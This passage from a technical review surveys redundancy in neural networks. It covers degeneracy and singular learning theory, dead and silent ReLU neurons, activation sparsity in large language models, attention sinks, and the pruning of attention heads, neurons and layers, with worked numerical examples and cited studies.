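Exact copies are less stable in networks with several outputs. *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) proves that splitting a smooth or ReLU unit turns a minimum into a saddle under fairly mild conditions. Adding a ReLU unit that is silent on all the training data always preserves the minimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) proves a similar result for one-hidden-layer networks with any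 activation function that is constant over some interval. According to *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), any split preserves a local minimum if small changes in the original unit's weights leave its output unchanged on the training data, as can happen when that unit is silent.

These results make silent ReLU units more likely than active duplicates to remain permanently. The exception is a network that fits its training data perfectly. No parameter setting can then have a lower loss, so all the constructions give global minima, and only something other than the training error can favour one over another.

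A penalty on large weights is one such influence. Fukumizu and colleagues argue that it favours inactive units over copies, because an inactive unit can have all its weights at zero. For a unit with a = w = 1 and no bias, the squared weights sum to 2, compared with 2.5 for two copies that share its outgoing weight equally. But a ReLU unit's output scales with its incoming weights, so each copy could instead have incoming and outgoing weights of about 0.71. The squared weights then also sum to 2, so a squared penalty does not favour one ReLU unit over two copies. A penalty on absolute values still favours the single unit, with a total of 2 compared with 2.83 for these copies.

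### The volume of good settings

Degeneracy makes some solutions occupy more of the parameter space than others. A neural network's parameter space is singular where units duplicate one another or stop contributing to the output. Amari, Park and Ozeki explain in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters, degenerates at these points.

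Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes solutions of this kind by their volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ

where C is a constant and λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as ε falls.

If a model has two parameters and its loss is L = w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is L = w₁² instead, the second parameter has no effect. When both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the settings with loss below ε then form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the strip's area is about 127 times the disc's. In simple cases like these, 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss, which is two for the disc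 and one for the strip.

The theory was built for a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it on each example. After n examples, such a learner in effect favours the solution with the lower value of nL + λ log n. With 10,000 examples, it can prefer a solution whose λ is smaller by 1 even if the loss per example is up to about 0.0009 higher. As n grows, this acceptable difference in loss shrinks towards zero.

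Gradient descent does not make this comparison. On L = w₁², it moves w₁ towards zero and leaves w₂ at its starting value. A random start or noisy updates may make large regions easier to reach, but the volume formula does not prove that training finds them. Nor does it show that the solutions in a large region contain removable units. Even an indispensable ReLU unit adds a free direction, because doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged.

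In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) list further obstacles to applying the theory to real networks. Training often stops before reaching a minimum, and two different functions can have the same average loss. They therefore replace the training loss with the mean squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's.

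Bushnaq and colleagues also measure λ at a chosen ε instead of letting ε go to zero. In their example, L = c²w² + w⁴ with c small, the two terms are equal at w = c. At losses well above c⁴, the w⁴ term dominates and λ is about 1/4, while at losses well below c⁴, λ is 1/2. Whether a parameter counts fully can therefore depend on how much error one ignores. Ignoring some error is reasonable, because a trained network may contain noise as well as its main algorithm. They cite a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which ablating certain parts improved the loss.

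### Dead directions

A parameter can also matter only very weakly near the solution. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) defines a dead direction as a direction in parameter space along which the Fisher information falls to zero as the parameters approach a perfect solution. Suppose moving a distance t from the solution along some direction makes the model's predictions diverge from the true distribution in proportion to t²ᵏ. An ordinary direction has k = 1, and a dead direction has k ≥ 2. Under suitable smoothness conditions, each direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. For L = w₁² + w₂⁴, λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which is between the values for the disc and the strip.

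In a smooth network that fits its data perfectly, suppose two copies of a unit have equal outgoing weights. If their incoming weights move apart from w to w + d and w − d, the first-order effects cancel, so the output changes only in proportion to d² and the squared error grows as d⁴. The direction that separates the copies is therefore dead with k = 2, although both neurons may be highly active. A direction that doesn't change the output at all, such as a change in the weights of a silent ReLU unit, is a limiting case with infinite k.

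Shirodkar proves that the Fisher information along a dead direction falls as t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. In principle, measuring this rate gives k without estimating volumes by random sampling. The method recovers the right value when the experimenter moves the parameters towards the solution along a chosen line. It is less reliable on an actual training run, where changes in overall error can produce a close fit to the wrong exponent. Its predictions also do not hold for Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each parameter's update separately.

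### Three sources of degeneracy

Bushnaq and colleagues trace degeneracy to three patterns inside a network.

**Dependent activations.** One neuron's activity may be a fixed combination of others'. Suppose f₃ = f₁ + f₂ on all the training data. A neuron in the next layer that computes 2f₁ + 5f₂ + 3f₃ could get the same result from 5f₁ + 8f₂, without using f₃. The same is true of every neuron in the next layer, so if that layer has 100 neurons, one dependence frees 100 parameters. Exact copies, constant units and silent units are special cases.

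**Dependent gradients.** Later layers may not respond to some combination of the signals entering a layer. The weights that feed this combination can then change without affecting the output, at least to a first approximation. The simplest example is a neuron with a zero outgoing weight. In some cases this holds only for small changes, so the weights may not count as fully free.

**Synchronised neurons.** Two ReLU neurons are synchronised if they switch on for exactly the same training inputs. Their activity can still differ, since one may rise while the other falls when both are on. But both are linear on those inputs, so changes in their incoming weights can cancel in the next layer. If they feed a single output through positive weights a₁ and a₂, one neuron with incoming weights a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ can replace both. A search for nearly identical activity could miss this form of redundancy. Changes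 to attention heads in the same layer can cancel in a similar way if the heads' attention patterns match.

These patterns rarely hold exactly in a real network, but approximate versions still leave parameters nearly free at a given ε.

Bushnaq and colleagues also connect degeneracy to sparse interactions, meaning that few variables in one layer affect any given variable in the next. In the f₃ example, rewriting the weights disconnects f₃ from every neuron in the next layer. They prove that for dependent activations and synchronised neurons, one can rewrite the network so that each freed parameter corresponds to at least one pair of variables that do not interact. The neurons in the original network may all still be connected, and training won't necessarily find the sparse version by itself.

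### From degeneracy to modules

The same paper argues that degeneracy may favour modules. Suppose a network has two parts that exchange no information. If a change to the weights of one part is harmless, it stays harmless whatever happens in the other, so the free directions in the two parts add up.

Free directions in connected parts can interfere with each other. In the loss L = w₁²w₂², either parameter can vary freely while the other is zero, but both cannot vary freely together. This loss can describe a linear unit with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ whose correct output is zero, since setting either weight to zero silences the unit. The settings with zero loss form a cross rather than the whole plane, and the effective parameter count is 1 rather than 0.

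If one part of the network reads variables from another, a change that is harmless within the sending part is sure not to disrupt the receiving part only if it also leaves those variables unchanged. Each connection therefore tends to reduce the network's freedom to change harmlessly. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that this reduction depends on the logarithm of the connection's strength and disappears when the strength is below √ε. With ε = 0.000001, a connection of strength 1 has its full effect, one of about 0.03 has half, and one below 0.001 has none. If training tends to find solutions with more freedom, it should tend to find networks whose parts have few strong connections between them.

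Each step depends on an assumption. The comparison assumes all else is equal, so it fails if modular solutions need more parameters for some other reason, or if no modular solution reaches a low loss. The calculation keeps the connections between modules fixed, so it leaves out the freedom that comes from varying them. The logarithmic rule also assumes that the connections impose independent constraints of similar size. The preference for solutions with more freedom comes from the Bayesian theory, so it may not hold for gradient descent. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that non-modular solutions could be far more numerous in practice. A related method they tested for finding such structure worked on toy models but was much less useful on large language models.

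The argument concerns parts that exchange little information. Two such parts could both be active on every input, so even if the argument is right, it does not establish that modules are inactive. Using it to explain an apparently useless component also requires evidence that different tasks use different modules.

### How a ReLU neuron dies and revives

The slope formulas given earlier also explain why a ReLU neuron can stop learning. When w·x + b is negative, ReLU's output σ and slope σ′ are both zero. If this happens for every training input, every term in those formulas is zero, so the neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight all receive zero gradient. The neuron also sends no gradient back to earlier layers.

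For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(z − 0.5), where z ranges from 0 to 1 over the training data. The neuron is active whenever z exceeds 0.5. If one large update lowers its bias from −0.5 to −1.2, the input to the ReLU is at most −0.2, so the neuron outputs zero on all the training data. Plain gradient descent will not change its weights again as long as its output stays zero on all that data, even if a nonzero output could reduce the loss.

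The neuron can start firing again if its inputs change. Suppose z comes from an earlier layer as z = cx, with x between 0 and 1 and c = 1. No gradient passes through the silent neuron, but other neurons also use z, and gradients through them continue to change c. If c rises to 1.5, the silent neuron's sum reaches 0.3 at x = 1, and the neuron fires whenever x is above 0.8. Its own weights have not changed, but it now receives gradients and can learn again.

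Neurons in the first hidden layer cannot be revived this way, because their inputs are the training data themselves. New data can still activate them. Some training methods also change weights whose gradient is zero. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, will eventually revive a silent neuron with a positive bias if it shrinks the incoming weights but not the bias. Momentum, which carries forward part of earlier updates, may reactivate a newly silent neuron or push it further from activity.

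How easily a neuron revives depends on how far below zero its sum lies. A neuron whose largest sum is −0.01 may become active again after a slight change in an earlier layer, while one at −10 may stay inactive for the rest of training. Both output exactly zero, so an experimenter has to record the sum before the ReLU to tell them apart.

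## Recording activity: silent neurons and heads

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all its training data usually stops learning, so it can stay silent until the end of training. To find out how common silent neurons are, researchers run a trained network on a large amount of text or images and record each component's output without changing the network.

### Dead neurons in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted the dead neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022. OPT's MLP neurons use ReLU, so each one is either exactly zero or active on a given token, and the count doesn't require choosing a threshold. They recorded activity on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics exercises, legal texts, medical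 abstracts and proceedings of the European Parliament.

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models generally had more dead neurons, and their other neurons fired less often. The exception was the 350-million-parameter model, which had no dead neurons. It applies its rescaling step after each attention and MLP block, while the other models apply it before, so the placement of this step may matter as much as model size.

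Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly deal with simple patterns, such as particular words, which are few enough that a wide layer can give some of them a neuron each. Later layers deal with meanings, which are too numerous for that. As evidence, they searched the first half of each model for token detectors. A neuron qualified if it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of a few tokens, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. One responded to "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space.

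Each layer of the largest model mostly detected tokens that the layers below it did not, so the token detectors do not look like copies of one another. No layer detected more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detected over 10,000.

This account explains why the active neurons are so selective, but not why the others are silent. A wide early layer might have more neurons than there are common patterns to detect, leaving some unused. The silent neurons might instead detect patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues accept that possibility and note that it would fit their idea of dedicated neurons even better.

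The count for OPT's early layers fits the earlier suggestion that unused neurons lie in layers where features rarely share neurons. It fits less well with the superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers.

### How much a silence proves

Suppose a neuron fires on each token with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ

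If a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, the probability that it stays silent for N tokens falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If a neuron has not fired in N tokens, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fires on fewer than 3 in every N tokens.

For 20 million tokens, the limit is 0.00000015, or about one token in 6.7 million. Voita and colleagues put OPT's training data at 180 billion tokens. A neuron that fires at that rate would fire about 27,000 times in that much text, which may be enough for it to learn something useful about a rare name or programming error.

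The true limit is probably looser, because tokens are not independent. A rare word tends to occur several times in one document and not at all in most others. If the 20 million tokens came from 10,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each, and a neuron's firings clustered by document, the effective sample size would be closer to 10,000. The neuron could then fire in up to 0.03% of documents.

The limit also assumes that the experimenter picked the neuron in advance. If a layer had 10,000 neurons that all fired at exactly the limiting rate, about 500 would stay silent throughout the recording and be counted as dead. The calculation covers only text like the sample. For example, Voita and colleagues found some neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text. An experimenter who left out those positions would count these neurons as dead, however long the recording was.

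Researchers can still identify neurons that the network does not need from a much shorter recording. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons in each MLP. They recorded batches of 8,192 tokens, so a neuron that stayed silent throughout a batch could still fire on up to about one token in 2,700. At the end of training, 13.3% of the neurons in the first layer fired at least once in a batch, compared with 95.6% in the last layer.

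Most of the silent neurons in the first layer became silent during training, since 97% of the layer's neurons fired in the first batch. In the last layer, by contrast, about one in eight neurons were silent in the first batch, and nearly all of those were active by the end. Changes in earlier layers can bring a silent neuron back, as the previous section explained.

Wild and Anderson then tested whether the silent neurons mattered. After 50,000 of the planned million training steps, they identified the neurons that were silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. The model's accuracy did not differ detectably from that of a normal run. When they instead held the same number of randomly chosen neurons at zero, performance collapsed. So in this model, silence over 8,192 tokens was better evidence that a neuron was useless than the statistical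 limit alone would suggest.

The share of silent neurons in a layer is a poor guide to how narrow the layer could have been from the start. Wild and Anderson trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the corresponding layer of the earlier model had used. The new model performed substantially worse and also left many neurons unused. Its first layer used 1,364 of its 7,455 neurons, or 18%.

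In OPT, the layers with the most dead neurons were also those whose active neurons fired most rarely. Wild and Anderson's small model did not follow this pattern. Its first layer was mostly silent, but a neuron there that fired at all in a 512-token sequence fired on about a third of the tokens on average, compared with about 5% in the last layer. Few of the first-layer neurons can therefore have been detectors of single words, which weakens the idea of dedicated neurons.

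### Networks without exact zeros

Most language models since OPT have dropped plain ReLU. Their MLPs use a gated design, which Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, write as

MLP(x) = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x))

The matrices W_u and W_g each multiply the input x. The function σ, usually SiLU or GELU, turns W_g x into a gate, and ⊙ multiplies this gate by W_u x entry by entry. Each entry of the product is the activation of one neuron, and W_d maps the activations back to the residual stream.

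SiLU computes z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For negative z it gives a small negative number instead of zero, such as −0.27 at z = −1, −0.033 at z = −5 and −0.0005 at z = −10. The neuron's activation is exactly zero only if one of the two factors is zero, which almost never happens. By the strict definition, these models therefore have practically no dead neurons, even if some neurons contribute very little. Researchers instead choose a threshold and treat activations of smaller magnitude as zero.

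Szatkowski and colleagues keep the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a chosen share p of the total, and set the rest to zero. Suppose six neurons have activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, whose absolute values sum to 10. With p = 0.9, the first three stay and the other three become zero, so the sparsity is 50%. The researchers lower p until the model retains only 99% of its original accuracy, and call the sparsity at that point critical sparsity.

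In tests of the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on nine tasks, larger models generally tolerated more sparsity, although size alone did not determine how much. The same model also tolerated different amounts on different tasks. Tolerance also varied widely between tasks in LLaDA-8B, a language model that produces a whole text in parallel by repeatedly refining it. In one setting, its critical sparsity was 51% on a test of pronouns and 83% on a test of everyday physics.

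Critical sparsity can be high even when no neurons are silent. If the activations followed a bell curve centred on zero, the same rule would remove about half of them at p = 0.8. In the Gemma models, about the same share of values could be removed from the MLP's input as from the gate, even though the input has not just passed through an activation function that pushes values towards zero. Part of the measured sparsity probably arises because the values in almost any long list of numbers vary in size.

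Some recent models again produce exact zeros because they use squared ReLU, which squares positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured these zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, an open model from Nvidia, to save memory during training. On average, 92.7% of the activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches. In a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

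These percentages count zeros over all neurons and tokens, so they do not give the number of dead neurons. If every neuron fired independently on 7.3% of tokens, 92.7% of activations would be zero, but only about one neuron in 2,000 would be silent throughout a sample of 100 tokens. The average would be the same if 92.7% of neurons were dead and the rest fired on every token. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate count for each neuron.

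Mixture-of-experts models leave some components inactive by design. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and selects 8 of them for each token, so 94% of the experts are idle on that token. Szatkowski and colleagues found that activations inside the experts tolerated about as much sparsification as those in ordinary models, although some individual experts tolerated notably more.

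Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, examined whether neurons in the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B stay silent from one input to the next. They gave the model factual questions in ten languages and recorded each neuron's output at the last token, just before the model answered. They called a neuron non-activated on a question if its output was zero or negative in all ten languages. Non-activated neurons were the largest of their four groups on any one question, but fewer than 10% of them remained non-activated on every question in the test. When the researchers looked at every token of a question instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout.

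In this model, therefore, a neuron's silence on one example is very weak evidence that it is dead. This is compatible with Wild and Anderson's result, because their silent neurons had already failed to fire on any of 8,192 tokens. The cut-off at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since BLOOMZ uses GELU and a "non-activated" neuron may still output a small negative value. The set of active neurons changes from question to question, which shows that use depends on the input, as the idle-module explanation requires, but does not show that groups of neurons switch on together.

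Counts of dead neurons in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also depend on the threshold, because most of these models use GELU. Szatkowski and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues that connects sparse activations in vision transformers with better performance on corrupted images. These sparse activations vary with the image, so they are not evidence that particular neurons are dead.

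### Attention sinks

An attention head has no equivalent of ReLU's zero. It gives each available token a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero, even when no token is relevant. If the head scored 1,000 tokens equally, it would output the average of their value vectors, which could disturb the later layers.

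An attention sink avoids this. If the 1,000 tokens have a score of 0 and the sink has a score of 11.5, the sink takes 99% of the weight. If the sink's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 10, the output has a length of at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2. The head writes almost nothing, although a plot of its attention weights would show a strong pattern. With 10,000 tokens, the sink needs a score of only 13.8 to take the same share. Some designs add a gate or change the softmax formula so that a head can output zero without a sink.

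The first token works well as an attention sink because it is always available and, in many models, is a marker with no meaning of its own. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found that attention to this marker was concentrated in the deeper layers of three current models. They suggest that the interpretation of the text is largely settled by these layers, so many of their heads have nothing to add.

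In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied why attention scores for a sink are high in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, sound and text. Each score is the product of the current token's query vector and the key vector of a token it may attend to. The sink's key was much shorter than other keys but pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries. When the researchers set the key's largest entry to zero, most of the attention to the sink disappeared, and accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 54.1% to 48.6%.

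They take this as a sign that the sink's key carries information the model needs. But attention that leaves the sink has to go to other tokens, so the intervention also makes heads write vectors they would otherwise have suppressed. That unwanted output could instead explain the loss of accuracy, as it does in the spoofing cases described in the first section.

### Heads that write little

If a head writes almost nothing, zeroing its output should do no harm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this with their twelve measures of inactivity on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. There are six basic measures, and each comes in a raw form and in a form relative to the other heads in the same layer:

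- the average attention weight on the first token
- how narrowly the head concentrates its attention
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

The researchers tested the models on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, they calculated a measure for every head, zeroed the heads whose measure was beyond a threshold and recorded the model's answer. They then zeroed as many heads as they could while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

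With the best measure for each model, the researchers could zero 12.2% of the heads on average, with a range of about 6% to 21%. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could zero 17%, or about 175 of the 1,024 heads. Attention to the first token, the usual sign of a sink, identified only 4.6% on average. The 12.2% average slightly favors the new measures, because the researchers picked the best one for each model on the same exam they used to report the result. But they could zero even more heads on two other tests, 21% on everyday physics and 14% on pronouns.

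The most reliable measure was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer, which ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. Attention to the first token was a poor measure, partly because attention sinks can fall on other tokens. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink, and the OLMo-2 models have an additional sink later in the sequence. Attention weights also don't reflect the length of the value vectors they multiply, so a head can spread its attention over many tokens and still write little if their value vectors are short.

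The removable heads did not necessarily have outputs near zero. To flag 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model on MMLU, the researchers had to set the threshold at 46% of the layer's average output, so some flagged heads must have had outputs almost half the average. The model could do without these heads on MMLU, so the result is evidence about which heads can be pruned as well as which are inactive.

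The set of inactive heads also changed from one input to the next, so zeroing 12% of the heads on each question does not mean that the same 12% could be removed permanently. The researchers did not test text generation, and they note that wrongly removing one head there could spoil everything that follows.

### Sink heads with opposite effects

Sok and colleagues found more support for using attention to the first token to choose which heads to remove. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing heads that gave most of their attention to the first token had almost no effect. Removing heads that gave it little attention had more varied effects, and in some cases clearly lowered accuracy. The early layers followed this pattern less closely. In Llama, removing heads from some early layers occasionally lowered accuracy even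 though those layers gave the first token a good deal of attention. In the other two models, removing early heads had little effect even though they attended to other tokens.

Yoo and colleagues found no such pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni when they tested it on questions about whether objects and sounds were present in a video. One head gave an average of 75.5% of its attention to the sink, and removing it raised accuracy on the two parts of the test by 0.9% and 0.5%. Another gave 77.6%, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.4% and 0.5%.

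This result comes from one model and one benchmark, and the heads with the clearest effects come from a sweep over many heads, where chance alone would produce some extremes. The result is still plausible because the sink score is an average over tokens. A head that puts about three-quarters of its attention on the sink at every token, and uses the rest for a steady contribution, would have the same score as a head that attends only to the sink on three-quarters of the tokens and does something important on the remaining quarter. The second head would be idle on most tokens but essential for a few, and it would be hard to find with a test that rarely needed it.

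The sink's contribution to a head's output can matter too. Yoo and colleagues separate this contribution from that of all other tokens. If nearly every token attends to the sink, its value vector acts as a constant that the head adds everywhere. This vector may be short, but the later layers were trained with it in place. When the researchers turned the outputs of heads slightly towards it, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on each of the three parts of the test.

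### Activity and usefulness

A neuron that fires even once is not dead, and a longer recording could still show that an apparently dead neuron fires rarely. Recording activity on different tasks can likewise distinguish a dead neuron from an idle one. But recording cannot rule out that a silent neuron is a backup that another component keeps silent on every input, as in the tiny network (e) of the first section.

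Recordings are a weaker guide to whether activity is useful. Researchers often look mainly at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, assuming that these account for most of its effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this assumption in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They zeroed its channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in an image) one at a time and measured the effect on each image in a standard test set. The 0.2% of images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The half that activated it least accounted for 23%, and for about 45% in the first layer. A threshold that treats weak activity as silence would miss this part of a channel's effect.

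Strong activity can also have no effect. A layer multiplies each head's output by that head's own matrix and adds the results. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that two heads' contributions can cancel in this sum. If one head always adds a vector v and another always adds −v, both look active in a recording, but the layer's output is the same as if neither existed. Removing only one of them would disturb the network.

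## Removing heads, neurons and layers

Removing a component can establish whether the rest of a network depends on it, which recording its output cannot. In 2019, two groups removed attention heads from transformers and reached very different figures for how many heads a model can do without. Only one group kept training the network while removing heads.

### Attention heads in translation models and BERT

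Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied an English-to-French translation model and a version of BERT trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. They zeroed heads in the trained models without retraining. The translation model's encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation. The model is scored in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

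Michel and colleagues removed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time from a model that scored 36.05 when intact. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points. These small losses could have several explanations, as in the tiny networks of the first section.

Keeping only the best head in a layer and zeroing the others caused no significant loss of accuracy in any layer of BERT, and little loss in most layers of the translation model. The clear exception was the last layer in which the decoder attends to the source sentence, where the score fell by 13.56 points.

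To remove heads from the whole network at once, they ranked each head h by

I_h = average over inputs x of |a_h(x) · ∂L/∂a_h(x)|

where a_h(x) is the head's output and L is the loss. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. Taking its absolute value prevents inputs on which the head helps from cancelling inputs on which it does harm. Starting with the lowest-ranked heads, they could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell noticeably. Beyond that it fell sharply. This ranking worked better than one based on the measured loss from removing each head alone, so single removals were a poor guide to what a group of heads contributed.

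In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed a much larger share of the heads from the encoder of an English-to-Russian model. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. By the end, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully closed. They kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it could not compensate for the missing heads.

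Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the Russian translation model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, an encoder cut to four heads lost 0.25 BLEU. When Michel and colleagues kept about a fifth of their encoder's heads, the score fell to around 30. The models and languages differ, but continued training probably explains much of the gap, since it lets the remaining heads adjust. The Russian result therefore shows that the encoder could learn to translate nearly as well with ten heads, though the other 38 may have contributed before they were removed.

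The last heads to be pruned had recognisable roles. Some nearly always attended to a neighbouring word, and others to a grammatically related one, such as a verb's subject. A model pruned to 17 heads still had a head for every role Voita and colleagues had identified. In the full model, several heads tracked the same grammatical relation, which suggests some duplication. Kadem and Zheng list the heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important in this study, but the study's own results put them among the most important.

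Michel and colleagues also repeated their pruning at each stage of training on a smaller German-to-English model. After one or two passes through the data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their importance ranking. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score. The spare heads in the finished model had therefore probably contributed earlier in training. Spare heads may also help the model train, since Voita and colleagues' pruned models scored 0.2 to 0.6 BLEU higher than models trained from scratch with the same number of heads.

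### Random subsets of neurons

Redundancy can also exist even when no neuron is a spare. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in image classifiers in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations, on randomly chosen neurons from the last hidden layer of a trained network. They then compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

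If n is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest number of random neurons whose probes reach on average 90% of the full layer's accuracy, their measure of diffused redundancy is

DR = 1 − f/n

The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons. For a task with ten kinds of object, DR was 0.9, so about 205 randomly chosen neurons were enough. DR was also 0.9 for 37 breeds of pet, but 0.5 for a task with 100 kinds of object and 0.2 for 102 species of flower. The results varied little between random selections of neurons.

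The useful information must be available from many different groups of neurons, because unused neurons could not explain this result. If all the information were in 205 of the 2,048 neurons, a random pick of 205 would contain only about 20 of them, and a probe trained on that pick should usually do much worse than one trained on the whole layer.

Neurons can be redundant even when all of them are active and no two are alike. If 100 neurons each carry a different mixture of ten signals, almost any ten of them are enough to recover all the signals, because they give ten equations in ten unknowns. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that a large enough random set of k neurons gave about the same accuracy as the layer's top k principal components, the k directions along which its activity varies most.

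The experiment therefore rules out a large number of unused neurons as the source of the redundancy, but it does not show whether neurons duplicate one another or each carry a small share of the information. It also measures the information in the layer rather than the behaviour of the original network. Each probe learned new weights for the neurons it received, but the network's own output weights would not adjust in this way if most of the layer were removed.

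### Whole layers

A transformer can still run with whole layers missing, although the remaining layers receive a residual stream they did not encounter in training.

The first results on large language models suggested that many layers were expendable. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that in 2024 Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of a model's layers with little loss. That year, Men and colleagues also introduced ShortGPT, a method that compares the residual stream before and after each layer and deletes the layers that change its direction least. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models pruned this way kept up to 85% of their accuracy after losing 20–30% of their layers.

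A layer that barely changes the residual stream's direction may still contribute something new. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 layers, the stream has length √20. The next layer turns it by about 13°, so the cosine similarity between the stream before and after that layer is √(20/21), or about 0.98. This layer would count as nearly redundant under ShortGPT's measure, even though no other layer supplies its contribution.

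Gahtan and colleagues develop this objection into a measure of effective depth, which falls as the residual streams at different layers become more alike. It equals 1 if the streams are all alike and L if all L layers have unrelated streams. If the layers add equally large, unrelated vectors, it equals 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 however many layers there are. Of the sixteen language models they measured, fifteen fell below this baseline, mostly by 20–44%. They attribute most of the gap to correlations between what different layers add. So there is some overlap in what the layers add, but much of the similarity between streams arises because each layer adds to the stream it receives.

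In a 2025 study, Csordás and colleagues measured each layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. According to a summary by Gahtan and colleagues, layers in the second half contributed far less than those in the first. One proposed reason is the position of the rescaling step, which affects how layers develop in training.

Removing layers from current models also does more damage than the early accuracy figures suggest. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied ShortGPT to several models without retraining and measured perplexity, which expresses uncertainty about the next token as roughly the number of equally likely options. Removing seven of OLMo-3-7B's 32 layers raised average perplexity from 14 to 30, and removing seven of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers raised it from 14 to 263.

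They traced this difference to where the similar layers lie. In Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, layers mostly resemble their neighbours, while in Qwen models the similarity extends across more of the network. Their own method groups similar layers and spreads the removals over the groups. Removing the same number of layers this way raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity only to 28. Much of the damage from layer pruning can therefore come from removing a bad combination of layers.

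### Averaging or step-by-step computation

Why should a network have many layers that each do a little? Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three ways of using depth:

- In composition, each layer builds more abstract features from those below it.
- In step-by-step computation, the layers follow a smooth path, and each moves the residual stream a short distance along it.
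- In averaging, each layer makes a rough attempt at the same overall change, and the layers' errors partly cancel.

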